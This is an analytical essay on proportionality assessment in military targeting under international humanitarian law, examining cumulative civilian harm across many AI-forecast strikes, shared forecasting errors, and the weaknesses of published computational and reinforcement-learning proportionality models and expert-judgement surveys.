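Some political considerations don't belong in the assessment, even when a person supplies them. Van den Boogaard quotes the legal scholar Enzo Cannizzaro, who holds that proportionality in the conduct of war depends on the immediate aims of each military action, not on the mission's ultimate goals. The justice of the war can't count, but a minister's decision to cross the river on Thursday can, because it changes what destroying a bridge on Wednesday would achieve.

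### Forty strikes and their total

In a hypothetical operation, an air force plans 40 strikes on depots, bridges and relay stations to leave an enemy corps without supplies for ten days. A learned system forecasts three civilian deaths from each strike. The operational commander thinks the whole operation would justify at most 150 civilian deaths, though no legal source sets this limit.

If each of 40 strikes is forecast to cause three deaths, the total is 120. Officers who check the strikes one at a time never see that total, and if only strikes with ten or more expected deaths need approval from a higher command, none of the 40 will reach that command.

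The simplest remedy is for the operational staff to add up the forecasts and compare the total with the advantage of the whole operation, before it starts and while it continues. They need numbers to do this. Van den Boogaard's thesis suggests rating harm and advantage on a five-step scale from "marginal" to "massive", which might help a commander think about one strike. But 40 ratings of "minor" don't add up to any particular rating, so the strike planners would have to send their forecasts as well as the ratings.

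The law gives the staff only limited reason to add up the harm from separate attacks. In its Kupreškić case, about an attack on a Bosnian village, the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) accepted that the cumulative effect of repeated attacks may make them illegal even if no single attack is. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor was more cautious, saying that lawful attacks do not amount to a crime merely because there are many of them. Georgetown Law, which runs a project on cumulative civilian harm, says that law and policy don't adequately require decision-makers to consider how harm builds up over time.

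Totals can also be hard to obtain when leaders most need them. Van den Boogaard describes an assessment made by Britain's Ministry of Defence two months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The ministry couldn't add up forecasts for the air campaign because it had not yet defined the targets well enough. Its analysis of operations over Iraq in 1998 and 1999 suggested about 150 civilians killed and 500 injured. For fighting in Basra, it used experience from the Second World War and expected another 200 to 2,000 civilian casualties. Van den Boogaard doubts that experience was still relevant, but he welcomes the attempt to learn from earlier wars. He also finds no estimate of the military gain in the published account, and without one the casualty figures can't show whether the plan was proportionate.

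As with the river crossing, a total can hide a strike that would not be justified on its own. The total is still 120 if 39 strikes are expected to kill one person each and the fortieth is expected to kill 81. According to an article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, attacking states generally prefer to assess a campaign as a whole, because attacks that cause less harm can then offset those that cause more.

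### One advantage counted forty times

If the software assigns the advantage of the whole operation to each of the 40 strikes, it counts the enemy corps's ten days without supplies 40 times. Even a strike with 100 expected deaths would then fall within the commander's limit of 150, and 40 such strikes would be expected to kill 4,000 people.

Gillard argues in *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments* that harm and advantage must be assessed using the same definition of the attack and the same period. Her example is cluster munitions, whose unexploded bomblets may keep enemy troops out of an area for months. If the attacker counts that as an advantage, it must also consider the civilians whom the bomblets may injure in those months. For the 40 strikes, her rule would let the staff compare the 120 deaths with the advantage of the whole operation, or one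 strike's deaths with that strike's contribution to it.

But one strike's contribution can be difficult to define. Suppose that any 30 of the 40 strikes would be enough to cut off the corps. Leaving out any single strike would then make no difference, so each one appears to contribute nothing, even though the operation as a whole has value. Game theorists handle such cases with the Shapley value, which averages what a member adds to a group over every order in which the members could join. If the 40 targets are interchangeable, each strike receives one-fortieth of the advantage. On the commander's view, that share would justify 150 ÷ 40 = 3.75 deaths, so a strike expected to kill three people would count as proportionate.

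Real targets are rarely interchangeable, so calculating the Shapley value exactly for 40 strikes would require a forecast of the enemy's supplies for each of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible combinations. Software could estimate the value from a sample of combinations. But the Shapley value is only one reasonable way to divide the credit among the strikes, and no battlefield observation could show that it was the correct one.

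Van den Boogaard's idea of constant updates avoids part of this problem. If the first 30 strikes succeed, there is nothing to gain from the other ten, and cancelling them would spare about 30 people. But the staff have to know that the first 30 succeeded. They may see smoke over a depot and still not know whether the enemy can use it, and a cautious commander will be tempted to carry on with the remaining strikes.

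### Errors that many forecasts share

Suppose the error in each of the 40 forecasts has a standard deviation of two deaths, meaning that a forecast typically misses by about two deaths in either direction. If the errors are independent, some strikes kill more people than forecast and others fewer, so the errors partly cancel. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 40 × 2² = 160, so the total has a standard deviation of √160, or about 12.6 deaths. If the errors are fully shared, all 40 forecasts miss by the same amount in the same direction, and the standard deviation of the total is 40 × 2 = 80 deaths.

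Most cases will lie between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between any two errors, the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √(40 × (1 + 39*r*)). The chances below assume that the possible tolls follow a bell curve centred on 120.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that more than 150 civilians die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12.6 | About 1% |
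| 0.1 | 28 | About 14% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 80 | About 35% |

Even a weak correlation between errors more than doubles the uncertainty. Some correlation is likely with a learned system because it may use the same outdated population map for every target. It may also have learned that dark buildings are usually empty, which would cause errors in every district if the whole region has lost power. Forty planners working separately would probably make more varied mistakes, although they would share any that came from a common manual.

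Shared errors can affect the advantage estimate too. Van den Boogaard recalls the American strikes of 2003 aimed at killing Saddam Hussein and other senior Iraqis. Marc Garlasco, who had run high-value targeting for the United States, said in an interview that 50 strikes killed a couple of hundred civilians and hit none of the intended people. If each strike had had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, all 50 would fail in only about one in 200 such campaigns. The result suggests that the chances were much lower or that the strikes shared a fault. According to van den Boogaard, the attackers knew that their information was very unreliable.

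The strike planners can send up each forecast's uncertainty and a list of the data it relied on. The operational staff could then see that 40 forecasts depend on one map, and check the map. They would still have to guess how correlated the forecasts' errors are unless they had records from many comparable operations, and a new kind of war could make those records misleading.

A commander who knows the uncertainty must also decide what to do about it. The expected toll is 120 in every row of the table, and the Protocol doesn't settle whether a one-in-three chance of exceeding 150 makes the operation harder to justify. Van den Boogaard's thesis proposes treating the probability that an attack will go as planned as a third factor, alongside harm and advantage. He rejects a Harvard manual's standard of "more likely than not" and says commanders should be very confident that the attack will go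 as planned. If success is unlikely, he would accept far less civilian harm. His proposal would make the commander consider the uncertainty, but the standard of "very confident" is hardly easier to apply than that of "excessive" harm.

### Forecasts that are all too low

A system may also underestimate harm consistently. If each forecast is 30 per cent below the true expected toll, a forecast of three deaths corresponds to a true figure of about 4.3 (3 ÷ 0.7). The true expected total is then about 171, well above the commander's limit. Such errors do not cancel out over more strikes, and the system's uncertainty estimates may not reveal the problem if it learned from data with the same fault.

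Weapon failures can cause a smaller error of this kind. If each strike planner ignores the one-in-twenty chance of a stray bomb, and a stray bomb would kill ten extra people on average, the 40 forecasts together omit 40 × 0.05 × 10 = 20 expected deaths. If the operational staff just add up the forecasts, their total will omit those deaths too.

The remedy is to compare forecasts with actual tolls as the operation proceeds and correct the remaining forecasts. After ten strikes, about 43 people would have died instead of the predicted 30. If the errors are otherwise independent, that gap is about twice as large as chance alone would typically produce, so the staff should at least suspect that the forecasts are too low. But people have to die before the comparison is possible, and the count may also be too low. An air force that looks only from above can miss bodies under rubble. If it classes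 some dead farmers as fighters, as the forecasting system did, its count will match the forecasts even though both are too low.

Planners should send both their best forecast and their worst case, clearly labelled, rather than make every forecast deliberately high. Van den Boogaard notes that sophisticated forces already assume the worst case for civilians when they estimate collateral damage, which is a sensible precaution for one strike. But the total of 40 worst cases is very unlikely to occur unless the forecasts share the same errors, and a commander who has learned that the totals are inflated may start to discount them.

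### Damage to shared water and power

So far the example has assumed that the harm from 40 strikes is the sum of the harm from each. That assumption fails when the targets belong to the same network. Suppose that three substations supply a city's water pumps, and any one of them can keep the pumps running. A strike on one substation would not interrupt the water supply, so the system forecasts no indirect deaths from any of the three strikes, and the sum is zero. But if the air force destroys all three, 200,000 people lose clean water.

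The sum can also be too high. If three strikes would each cut the same power line, each forecast will include the same blackout, and the sum will count it three times.

Gillard describes how such damage spreads when an attack on the electricity supply stops water purification and people then fall ill from dirty water. She sees no basis for excluding foreseeable harm merely because it happens later or far away. But a longer chain of causes makes the outcome harder to foresee, because there are more opportunities for somebody to intervene, for instance by repairing the supply.

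Van den Boogaard argues convincingly in his thesis that planners at the operational level can foresee these indirect effects more easily, but he goes too far in saying that the effects don't enter the assessment of a single tactical attack. A crew sent to bomb the last working substation can cause the entire water failure with one strike, and the assessment of that strike has to include the failure. The earlier strikes also matter because they removed the spare capacity, even though nobody lost water at the time.

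A better method is to simulate the whole network with every planned strike included. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon, an independent legal researcher, points out that energy planners already use AI to anticipate how one failure leads to others. In her example, a military system would model a power grid to estimate how long an outage would last and how it would affect hospitals and the water supply. A commander who once knew only that a blackout was possible might now have a forecast of its length. Geairon argues that such tools raise the level of care expected of commanders without changing the law.

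She also warns that the results can look more precise than they are. People improvise repairs and find other sources of supply, and aid workers use informal routes that appear in no database. A model that leaves out repairs may predict too much harm, and one that leaves out an aid route may miss the consequences of bombing it. The model also does not solve the problem of divided responsibility. Allies, the enemy and earlier campaigns may all have damaged the same grid, so a staff that enters only its own strikes will get the grid's starting condition wrong.

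Mental harm may build up in a similar way, since the fortieth night of bombing can affect a child differently from the first. Diamond and van Benthem argue that parties to a conflict must set up a framework for applying existing legal protections to cumulative mental harm. Such a framework could assign the task to someone, but the harm would still be difficult to forecast.

### When a ranking becomes a legal finding

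An assessment made at a higher level can also mislead people at a lower one. Suppose the operational system ranks a relay station fourth among 90 possible targets because losing it would probably disrupt the enemy's supplies more than losing most of the others would. An aircrew that receives this rank along with an order may take it as a finding that the strike is lawful, even though the system may not have considered who lives beside the station.

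A finding that the whole operation is lawful can cause the same misunderstanding. The commander may reasonably conclude that 120 deaths are acceptable for the operation, even though one of its strikes would kill 25 people for very little gain. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring something about one member of a group from a figure for the whole group.

The crew have some reason to defer. Bohrer and Osiel point out that an attack that seems indefensible to the people carrying it out may be justified by the wider operation, and that the reverse can happen. Requiring soldiers to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders spares them from judging plans they haven't seen, but it also means that they may carry out a moderately disproportionate strike. If the operational staff expect the crew to check the houses, and the crew assume that the staff already have, the houses may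 go unchecked.

Headquarters could reduce this risk by sending the crew the conditions its assessment depends on. For the relay station, these might be that no more than three people are nearby, that the crew use the small bomb, and that the supply operation is still going ahead. The assessment would expire at a stated time, and the crew would have to stop or ask again if a condition failed. But the conditions can cover only changes that somebody foresaw. Headquarters may also refuse to explain the target's value to the crew in case the enemy captures them. The crew could then notice extra civilians without knowing whether the advantage still justified the harm.

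The two directions can combine into circular reasoning. The strike planners approve each target partly because the operational staff ranked it highly, and the operational staff treat 40 approvals as evidence that the operation is proportionate. Each group relies on a judgement that the other hasn't made. Geairon recommends that forces keep a traceable record of how they interpreted and weighed the information behind each decision. If the record also showed which figures came from another headquarters, a legal adviser could discover that nobody had compared the 120 deaths with ten days of disrupted supplies. The commander would then have to make that comparison, and the record could not determine the right answer.

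## Computational models built to assess proportionality

Several researchers have designed software to make the proportionality comparison itself, not just to supply forecasts for it. Much of this work comes from the Netherlands. One group of lawyers and computer scientists turned the legal tests into formulas. Clara Maathuis, a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, has worked with co-authors to publish a series of small models, most of which sort attacks into "proportional" and "disproportional".

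### Harm divided by advantage

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), Kwik, Zurek and van Engers sketch a system that would take over all of a commander's targeting work, from sorting targets to testing proportionality. They present it as an exploration and do not claim it could be built in practice. They say a decision aid might need only some of its parts, such as the target sorting and the harm calculation.

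The system would list the available decisions, each of which combines a target, a weapon and a method of delivery, and forecast the possible results of each with their probabilities. It would then have to compare results as different as the death of a civilian and the delay of a brigade. Kwik and colleagues do this with "values", such as military advantage or the lives of civilians, which a result can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Human annotators would score each result on each value, and engineers would use those scores to train a program to predict them.

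Multiplying the scores by the probabilities gives an expected harm, IH, and an expected military advantage, MA. A decision passes the proportionality test if

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive.

Suppose the bomb meant for the command post in the warehouse has a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. Annotators score a hit at 22 for civilian harm and 60 for military advantage. A miss would strike the apartment block squarely and gain nothing, so they score it at 80 and 0. The expected harm is 0.95 × 22 + 0.05 × 80 = 24.9, the expected advantage is 0.95 × 60 = 57, and the ratio of harm to advantage is about 0.44. If p, the highest ratio allowed, is 0.5, the strike is legal. If the annotators had scored the military advantage of a hit at 45 instead of 60, the ratio would be about 0.58 and the same strike would be illegal.

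Kwik and colleagues give no value for p and don't say who should choose it. Agreeing on a value would not be enough, because what p means depends on the annotators' scale. Doubling every harm score has the same effect on the test as halving p.

They also write a formula for the duty to minimise harm, which selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to military advantage. It can therefore select a plan that kills eleven people over one that kills three, if the less deadly plan offers a much smaller advantage. This reading is defensible because the law lets commanders consider military success when they choose precautions, but a lawyer who thought the duty stricter would need a different formula.

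Higher commanders influence the system through goals, which Kwik and colleagues represent as minimum scores for a decision. The ratio of harm to advantage is also useful for moving between levels of command. If several strikes each stay within p, their total harm divided by their total advantage does too, provided that the total advantage is the sum of the individual advantages.

The proviso fails if the staff credit each of the three strikes with the whole river crossing. Suppose the crossing is worth 100 points, harm is measured in deaths, and p is 0.12. The strikes are expected to kill eleven, two and seven people, so their ratios are 0.11, 0.02 and 0.07. Each strike passes, although the three together have a ratio of 0.20, which is above p. If the staff instead divide the points into 55, 10 and 35, each strike has a ratio of 0.20 and fails. The formula does not specify how to divide the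 advantage, so somebody has to decide the level of command at which to assess it before using the formula.

Kwik and colleagues keep the legal tests in explicit rules so that a reviewer can see which test a decision failed. They would allow opaque neural networks for the forecasts and scores, partly because the law sets no rigid standard for how commanders estimate harm and advantage. This division is sensible for forecasts, but scoring a result at 60 for military advantage is already an evaluation, so the hardest part of the judgement could end up in the opaque networks.

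They only briefly outline how to verify such a system, with statistical tests for the forecasting parts and formal and legal checks for the rules. A follow-up, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), presented a formal model and an experimental verification. In 2023 Zurek, Kwik and van Engers again proposed a framework based on the targeting cycle as one way to embed the legal rules in military AI. Experiments can show whether software applies its rules as written, but not that a particular p is the legal limit.

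*Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), which Zurek and van Engers wrote with Taylor Woodcock and Magdalena Pacholska, presents a weighting model for decision support. The model compares expected harm with expected advantage, so it too needs a rate of exchange between them. According to the Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022), the paper also raises legal and ethical issues, especially explainability and the reasonable commander standard.

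The Asser Institute (2023) reports that Woodcock, who helped to build one of these systems, later concluded that they can't yet make the proportionality judgement. Building one can still be useful, because writing the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage as a formula helps show which numbers the law does not provide.

### Learning what counts as "high"

Maathuis's models mostly use categories instead of scores. She and Sabarathinam Chockalingam began by studying the relevant factors in *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* and building a probabilistic model in *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* (2023). *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), by Maathuis and Scharringa, combines a neural network with fuzzy logic.

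In fuzzy logic, eleven deaths can count as "medium" to a degree of 0.6 and "high" to a degree of 0.2, whereas in ordinary logic they either count as "high" or do not. Each rule then applies to the degree that its conditions hold. Under one of Maathuis and Scharringa's rules, an attack is highly disproportional if injuries are low, deaths are high, civilian objects suffer damage and the military advantage is very low.

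Suppose a rule for medium deaths has the output 0, meaning proportional, and a rule for high deaths has the output 1, meaning disproportional. If the rules apply to degrees of 0.6 and 0.2, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined output is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is closer to proportional. Training adjusts the boundaries of the categories until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The examples therefore help determine how much harm counts as "high", although a commander might have assumed that the term had a set definition.

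Maathuis and Scharringa tested four versions of the model. With two possible verdicts, it was 72 per cent accurate when harm excluded psychological damage and 64 per cent accurate when harm included it. With four verdicts, ranging from proportional to very highly disproportional, it was 61 per cent accurate without psychological damage and 68 per cent accurate with it.

These percentages measure agreement with the labels in the data. Maathuis and Scharringa don't report how many examples they had, whether any came from a real attack or who labelled them, so even the best result is hard to interpret. In a set of rules that Maathuis used later, 34 of 54 situations are proportional, so a program that always answered "proportional" would be right 63 per cent of the time. If the data here had a similar balance, 72 per cent was a modest improvement on such a program.

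They conclude that the process is easier to model from either the simplest or the most detailed angle, but the evidence is weak. For instance, with 54 test examples, chance alone could easily produce the eight-point gap between the two-verdict versions.

### Fifty-four situations

Several of the later models describe an attack using the same four variables. Injuries, deaths and military advantage are each low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible situations, and a rule gives each one a verdict.

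*Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2025) uses rules of this kind in a simulation of many independent software agents. Under one rule, an attack is proportional if injuries and deaths are low, objects are damaged and the advantage is high. Under another, an attack is disproportional if injuries are medium, deaths are high, no objects are damaged and the advantage is low. Few people would dispute either verdict, but cases in the middle are harder to judge, such as medium deaths for a medium advantage.

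The article also contains a numerical version of the test. Harm (CD) combines the size of each possible harm with its probability, and advantage (MA) combines the importance of each objective with the chance of achieving it. An attack is proportional if MA ≥ α × CD and disproportional if CD > β × MA. Maathuis does not assign values to α and β. Every attack gets exactly one of the two classifications only if β = 1/α. For example, an attack with equal harm and advantage meets neither condition if α and β are both 2, and meets both conditions if they are both 0.5.

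A thousand agents assessed a thousand simulated scenarios and found 630 of them proportional. Maathuis takes this to mean that the military advantage justified the harm in about 63 per cent of cases. But 34 of 54 is also 63 per cent, and the simulation probably drew situations evenly from a similar table of rules. If so, it would have returned about 630 regardless of what happens in real wars.

*System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) has the same problem. At every time step, its model draws a level for each of the four factors, looks up the verdict and adds one to a running count. Of the 54 situations, 20 are disproportional when only physical harm counts and 24 when psychological harm is included. Over 100 simulated steps, including psychological harm raised the share of disproportional verdicts by about seven percentage points.

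That result doesn't require a simulation, because four extra rows out of 54 is 7.4 per cent. Maathuis also reports a statistical test that puts the probability of a chance result far below one in 10³⁰. The test shows that two tables that differ in four rows give different results when a computer samples them many times. It is not evidence about how psychological harm affects proportionality in war.

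The running count adds up verdicts rather than deaths, so it is not a way to assess a whole campaign. If 40 strikes are proportional, the count rises by 40 whether they kill 40 people or 400. System dynamics usually models feedback, for example between past harm and later decisions, but in the basic version of this model past verdicts do not affect later ones. Maathuis suggests adding such feedback in future and calibrating the model against records of past engagements.

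### Q-learning, worked through

Maathuis has also trained a program to learn the verdicts by trial and error. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to rewards. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action. After each action, it updates one entry:

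Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest table value for any action in that situation. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The learning rate α, which is unrelated to the threshold in the agent-based model, controls how far each experience moves the entry. The bracketed expression is the difference between the new estimate and the old one.

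*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* describes Maathuis's 2026 system, in which a program answers "proportional" or "disproportional" for each of the 54 situations. The reward is +10 if the answer matches an "expert rule" and −10 if it does not. In the version without psychological harm, the learning rate α is 0.1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and every entry in the table of values starts at zero. The program usually gives the answer with the higher value, but in one step out of ten it picks at random so that it also tries the alternative.

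Suppose that the program starts with low injuries, low deaths, damage to objects and a high advantage. It answers "proportional", the rule agrees, and it receives +10. The next situation still has zeros for both answers, so the new entry is

0 + 0.1 × [10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 1

That next situation has medium injuries, high deaths, no damage to objects and a low advantage. The program again answers "proportional", but the rule is "disproportional", so it receives −10. Suppose the situation after that happens to be the original one, whose best entry is now 1. The update is

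0 + 0.1 × [−10 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = −0.91

The next time the second situation comes up, "disproportional" still has a value of 0, which is higher than −0.91, so the program will usually choose "disproportional" and receive +10.

After many rounds, the entry for a correct answer approaches 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.9² × 10 and so on, which adds up to 100 if the program keeps answering correctly. The entry for a wrong answer followed by correct ones approaches −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80. The gap of 20 equals the difference between the two rewards. Looking ahead does not affect the choice, because the program draws each situation at random whatever it answered before. An "attack" in this system kills no one, provokes no enemy response and makes the next decision no harder.

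Maathuis reports 100 per cent accuracy, with all 34 proportional and 20 disproportional situations classified correctly. The program was trained on those same 54 situations, with rewards based on the right answer for each, so the result shows that it memorised the table. If Maathuis had kept ten situations out of the training, the program would have had zeros for both answers in each of them, and its answers would have been guesses.

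With psychological harm included, accuracy was again 100 per cent, with 22 situations classed as disproportional. The system-dynamics article of the same year has 24 for what appears to be the same case, so the two sets of rules must differ in at least two rows. Maathuis attributes both sets to expert judgement, but a program that perfectly reproduced one would be at most 96 per cent accurate when tested against the other.

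In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, Maathuis also tried two other learning methods on the 54 situations. SARSA is closely related to Q-learning, but it updates its table using the action the program actually takes next, not the best one available. PPO adjusts the probability of each answer directly, in small steps. PPO reached 100 per cent both with and without psychological harm, while SARSA reached only 44 per cent without it and 41 per cent with it.

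SARSA was right 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Maathuis attributes this to too little exploration and a bias in how the method builds on its own estimates. But she also reports that SARSA's total reward levelled off at about +48 per episode, which is hard to reconcile with that accuracy. On situations drawn evenly, a program with 44 per cent accuracy should lose points on average: 0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 10 = −1.2 per answer. The program or her method of measuring its accuracy may contain an error.

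Maathuis recommends PPO for uses that demand "uncompromising legal compliance", although she accepts that it may be overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely to work well on new ones). Agreement with 54 rules is a weak basis for the recommendation.

### A balance that depended on trust

Another simulation concerns how a person and a machine might make the assessment together. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes a hypothetical joint operation in which a cyber attack disables a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes so that aircraft can enter. The attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

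The simulation follows six changing quantities: the person's expertise, the AI system's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust in the system, the system's authority and the person's mental workload. Maathuis and Cools set the starting values themselves. Authority, for example, changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With trust at 0.40, awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, the rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the system's authority grows at first.

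For the first half-hour, the person and the system learn from each other, and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses and the system quickly loses its authority. The military advantage falls below zero while the expected harm remains high. The score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, so the team would have to delay the attack, change the plan or abandon it. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the balance between advantage and harm is fragile under high uncertainty.

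The collapse follows largely from the simulation's assumption that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI system has. But disabling the air defences does not become less valuable when planners stop trusting their software. The assumption could be defensible if an attack planned with less help from the system were less likely to succeed, but that would need evidence. At least one equation also looks wrong as printed, since it makes a person's workload fall faster when they do more of the work by hand.

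Maathuis and Cools describe a run with only one level of uncertainty, so they can't show that a calmer setting would have kept the balance stable. They say the model behaves as military doctrine would lead one to expect, such as by taking authority away from the machine when conditions are uncertain. That is a reasonable check on the teamwork, but it doesn't show that the proportionality score is right. The law also doesn't require harm to be acceptable for a certain share of an hour.

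### Where the verdicts came from

| Model | Source of the scores or verdicts | Scenarios | What the results were compared with | Level of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of harm to advantage | Future annotators | None | Nothing yet | Goals from higher levels, execution at the tactical level |
| Neural network with fuzzy logic | Not stated | Not stated | The labels in its data | Not specified |
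| Agent-based | Rules drawn from literature and field expertise | Simulated | Nothing outside the model | Not specified |
| System dynamics | Unnamed experts | Random draws from 54 situations | The same rules | Not specified |
| Q-learning, SARSA and PPO | Unnamed experts | 54 situations | The same 54 rules | Not specified |
| Human-machine team | Starting values set by Maathuis and Cools | One invented attack | Expected military behaviour | Planning of a joint operation |

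The 54-situation models leave out the level of command, although a company commander and a general may value the same radio mast differently. The models could therefore give different verdicts on the same strike, depending on who entered the military advantage, and the output would not show whose view it reflected. Maathuis writes in the agent-based article that proportionality involves all levels of command, but none of her rules includes the level.

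The labels are a more basic problem. They are the designers' own verdicts, so accuracy measures how closely the model agrees with its designers. If five of the 54 verdicts are legally wrong, a model that reproduces all 54 will score 100 per cent, while one that gives the legally correct answer in every case will score 91 per cent. High accuracy therefore can't show that the designers' judgement is lawful.

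This argument applies more to the excessiveness judgement than to the harm estimate. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models only the expected damage from attacking an enemy's AI system. Maathuis and Cools have demonstrated the model on one invented cyber attack, but after a real attack, investigators could in principle compare its forecasts with the actual damage. They can't check an excessiveness judgement this way.

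Better labels would help somewhat. Labels from a panel of experienced commanders and lawyers would have more authority than those from one research team, although experts often disagree. Court judgments would have even more authority, but courts have decided few such cases, and a criminal court may have decided only whether the harm was clearly excessive. A model trained on those judgments could learn where criminal liability begins and still permit attacks that violate the Protocol.

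A reviewer can also find some bad verdicts without knowing the correct ones. If two situations differ only in the number of deaths, the one with more deaths can't be proportional while the other is disproportional. Raising the military advantage shouldn't make a proportional attack disproportional either. The 54 situations contain 135 pairs that differ by one step in one factor, and a lawyer could check them all in an afternoon. The check might be worth doing because one sentence in the system-dynamics article lists higher military advantage among the factors that push a verdict towards "disproportional", though this may only be a wording mistake. Passing the check would not make a table lawful, since a table with all 54 situations marked proportional would also pass.

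### Weights that people can debate

The best defense of these models is that their assumptions are explicit. A commander who approves a strike on intuition may be unable to say what would have changed the decision. The system-dynamics model classifies an attack with low injuries, medium deaths, damage to objects and a low advantage as disproportional, and anyone who disagrees can point to that row. Comparing the versions with and without psychological harm shows how much the results depend on whether such harm counts, a legal question that lawyers could debate before a war. To set Kwik and colleagues' p, a government would similarly have to state how much harm it would accept for a given gain.

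This is a good reason to write such models, but it holds only if people can see the assumptions. The articles on the 54-situation models print only a few of the rows. They also don't say how many deaths count as "medium", so two officers could accept every rule and still disagree about the warehouse because one considers eleven deaths medium and the other considers them high. In Kwik and colleagues' framework, even if people debated p at length, a neural network could still produce the scores on either side of it.

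Agreement after a debate wouldn't make a verdict lawful either, because a group of officers could all place too little value on civilian lives. Their critics would at least have a number to object to, which critics don't have when the same officers rely on instinct. Gunneflo and Noll's concern about quantification still applies to that number.

Learning can make the assumptions harder to inspect. Maathuis's original rules give the verdict for each situation in one word. After training, the Q-table instead contains two numbers for each situation, such as 80 and 100, and a reader has to know how Q-learning works to see that they represent the same verdict. A legal adviser would find the 54 rules more useful in their original form.

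## Experiments on expert judgement and on reliance on machine advice

Expert labels would improve a model only if the experts roughly agree. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman and four colleagues tested whether they do. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes the experiment in detail and includes replies from two legal scholars.

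The researchers questioned 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The academics came from 11 countries. The officers had served 17 years on average, and about 62 per cent had combat experience.

### A headquarters and an air base

In the imagined war, country B has invaded country A without justification, and A has been fighting back for two weeks. Participants read about two possible strikes by A. One would hit B's general staff headquarters and weaken B's ability to run the war. The other would hit a small air base, one of B's three, and reduce air attacks in the area. Both targets are next to crowded neighbourhoods, and both opportunities will probably be gone by tomorrow. The researchers specified that no less deadly method would gain the same advantage, because people often confuse proportionality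 with necessity.

Participants who considered a target lawful could forbid any strike that endangered civilians, allow a strike almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the largest acceptable number of civilian deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The academics and officers chose the first two options less often than the public did, which Statman and colleagues take as a sign that the experts understood the rule.

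The table shows the numbers people named. A quarter of each group's answers were at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter were at or above the upper quartile.

| Target | Group | People who named a number | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 66 | 50 | 125 | 500 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 99 | 30 | 50 | 200 |
| Headquarters | Public | 196 | 10 | 47.5 | 100 |
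| Air base | Academics | 69 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Air base | Officers | 99 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Air base | Public | 160 | 12 | 40 | 100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of the academics would accept no more than 50 deaths, while another quarter would accept 500 or more. The public's answers were lower but had the same tenfold gap. A few enormous answers make the averages useless. The officers' median for the headquarters was 50 deaths, but their average was 11,448, which could result from a single officer answering about a million.

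Statman and colleagues set a fairly lenient standard for agreement: the distance between the quartiles could be no larger than the median. They divided the academics and the officers into Americans and others, and none of the four groups met the standard for either target. The ratio of that distance to the median ranged from 1.15 for the non-American academics to 5.43 for the American officers, both for the headquarters.

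Nationality affected the answers, but officers' combat experience and academics' fields made no real difference. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues connect the two findings by arguing that people become less sensitive to differences as numbers grow, so the answers of a group that names larger numbers will also tend to vary more.

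Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing quantity as a coefficient for converting military value into permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The limit p in Kwik and colleagues' formula requires the same kind of number.

The results may not represent all the participants, because fewer than half of the officers and fewer than a quarter of the academics named a number. The scenarios also gave little information about the military advantage, and stated that nobody could predict how either strike would affect the war or how many lives it would save on A's side. Two officers might therefore have named different numbers because they imagined different gains. Mordechai Kremnitzer, one of the two legal scholars who replied, lists differing estimates of the advantage as a cause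 of the disagreement, along with the vague rule and conflicting moral intuitions. The experiment can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from the excessiveness judgement itself.

### Whether experts agree on the order

People who disagree about how many deaths are acceptable could still agree about which attack justifies more harm. On average, the academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, whereas the public showed no reliable difference. The officers' median was 50 for both targets, but a difference appeared when the researchers compared each person's two answers.

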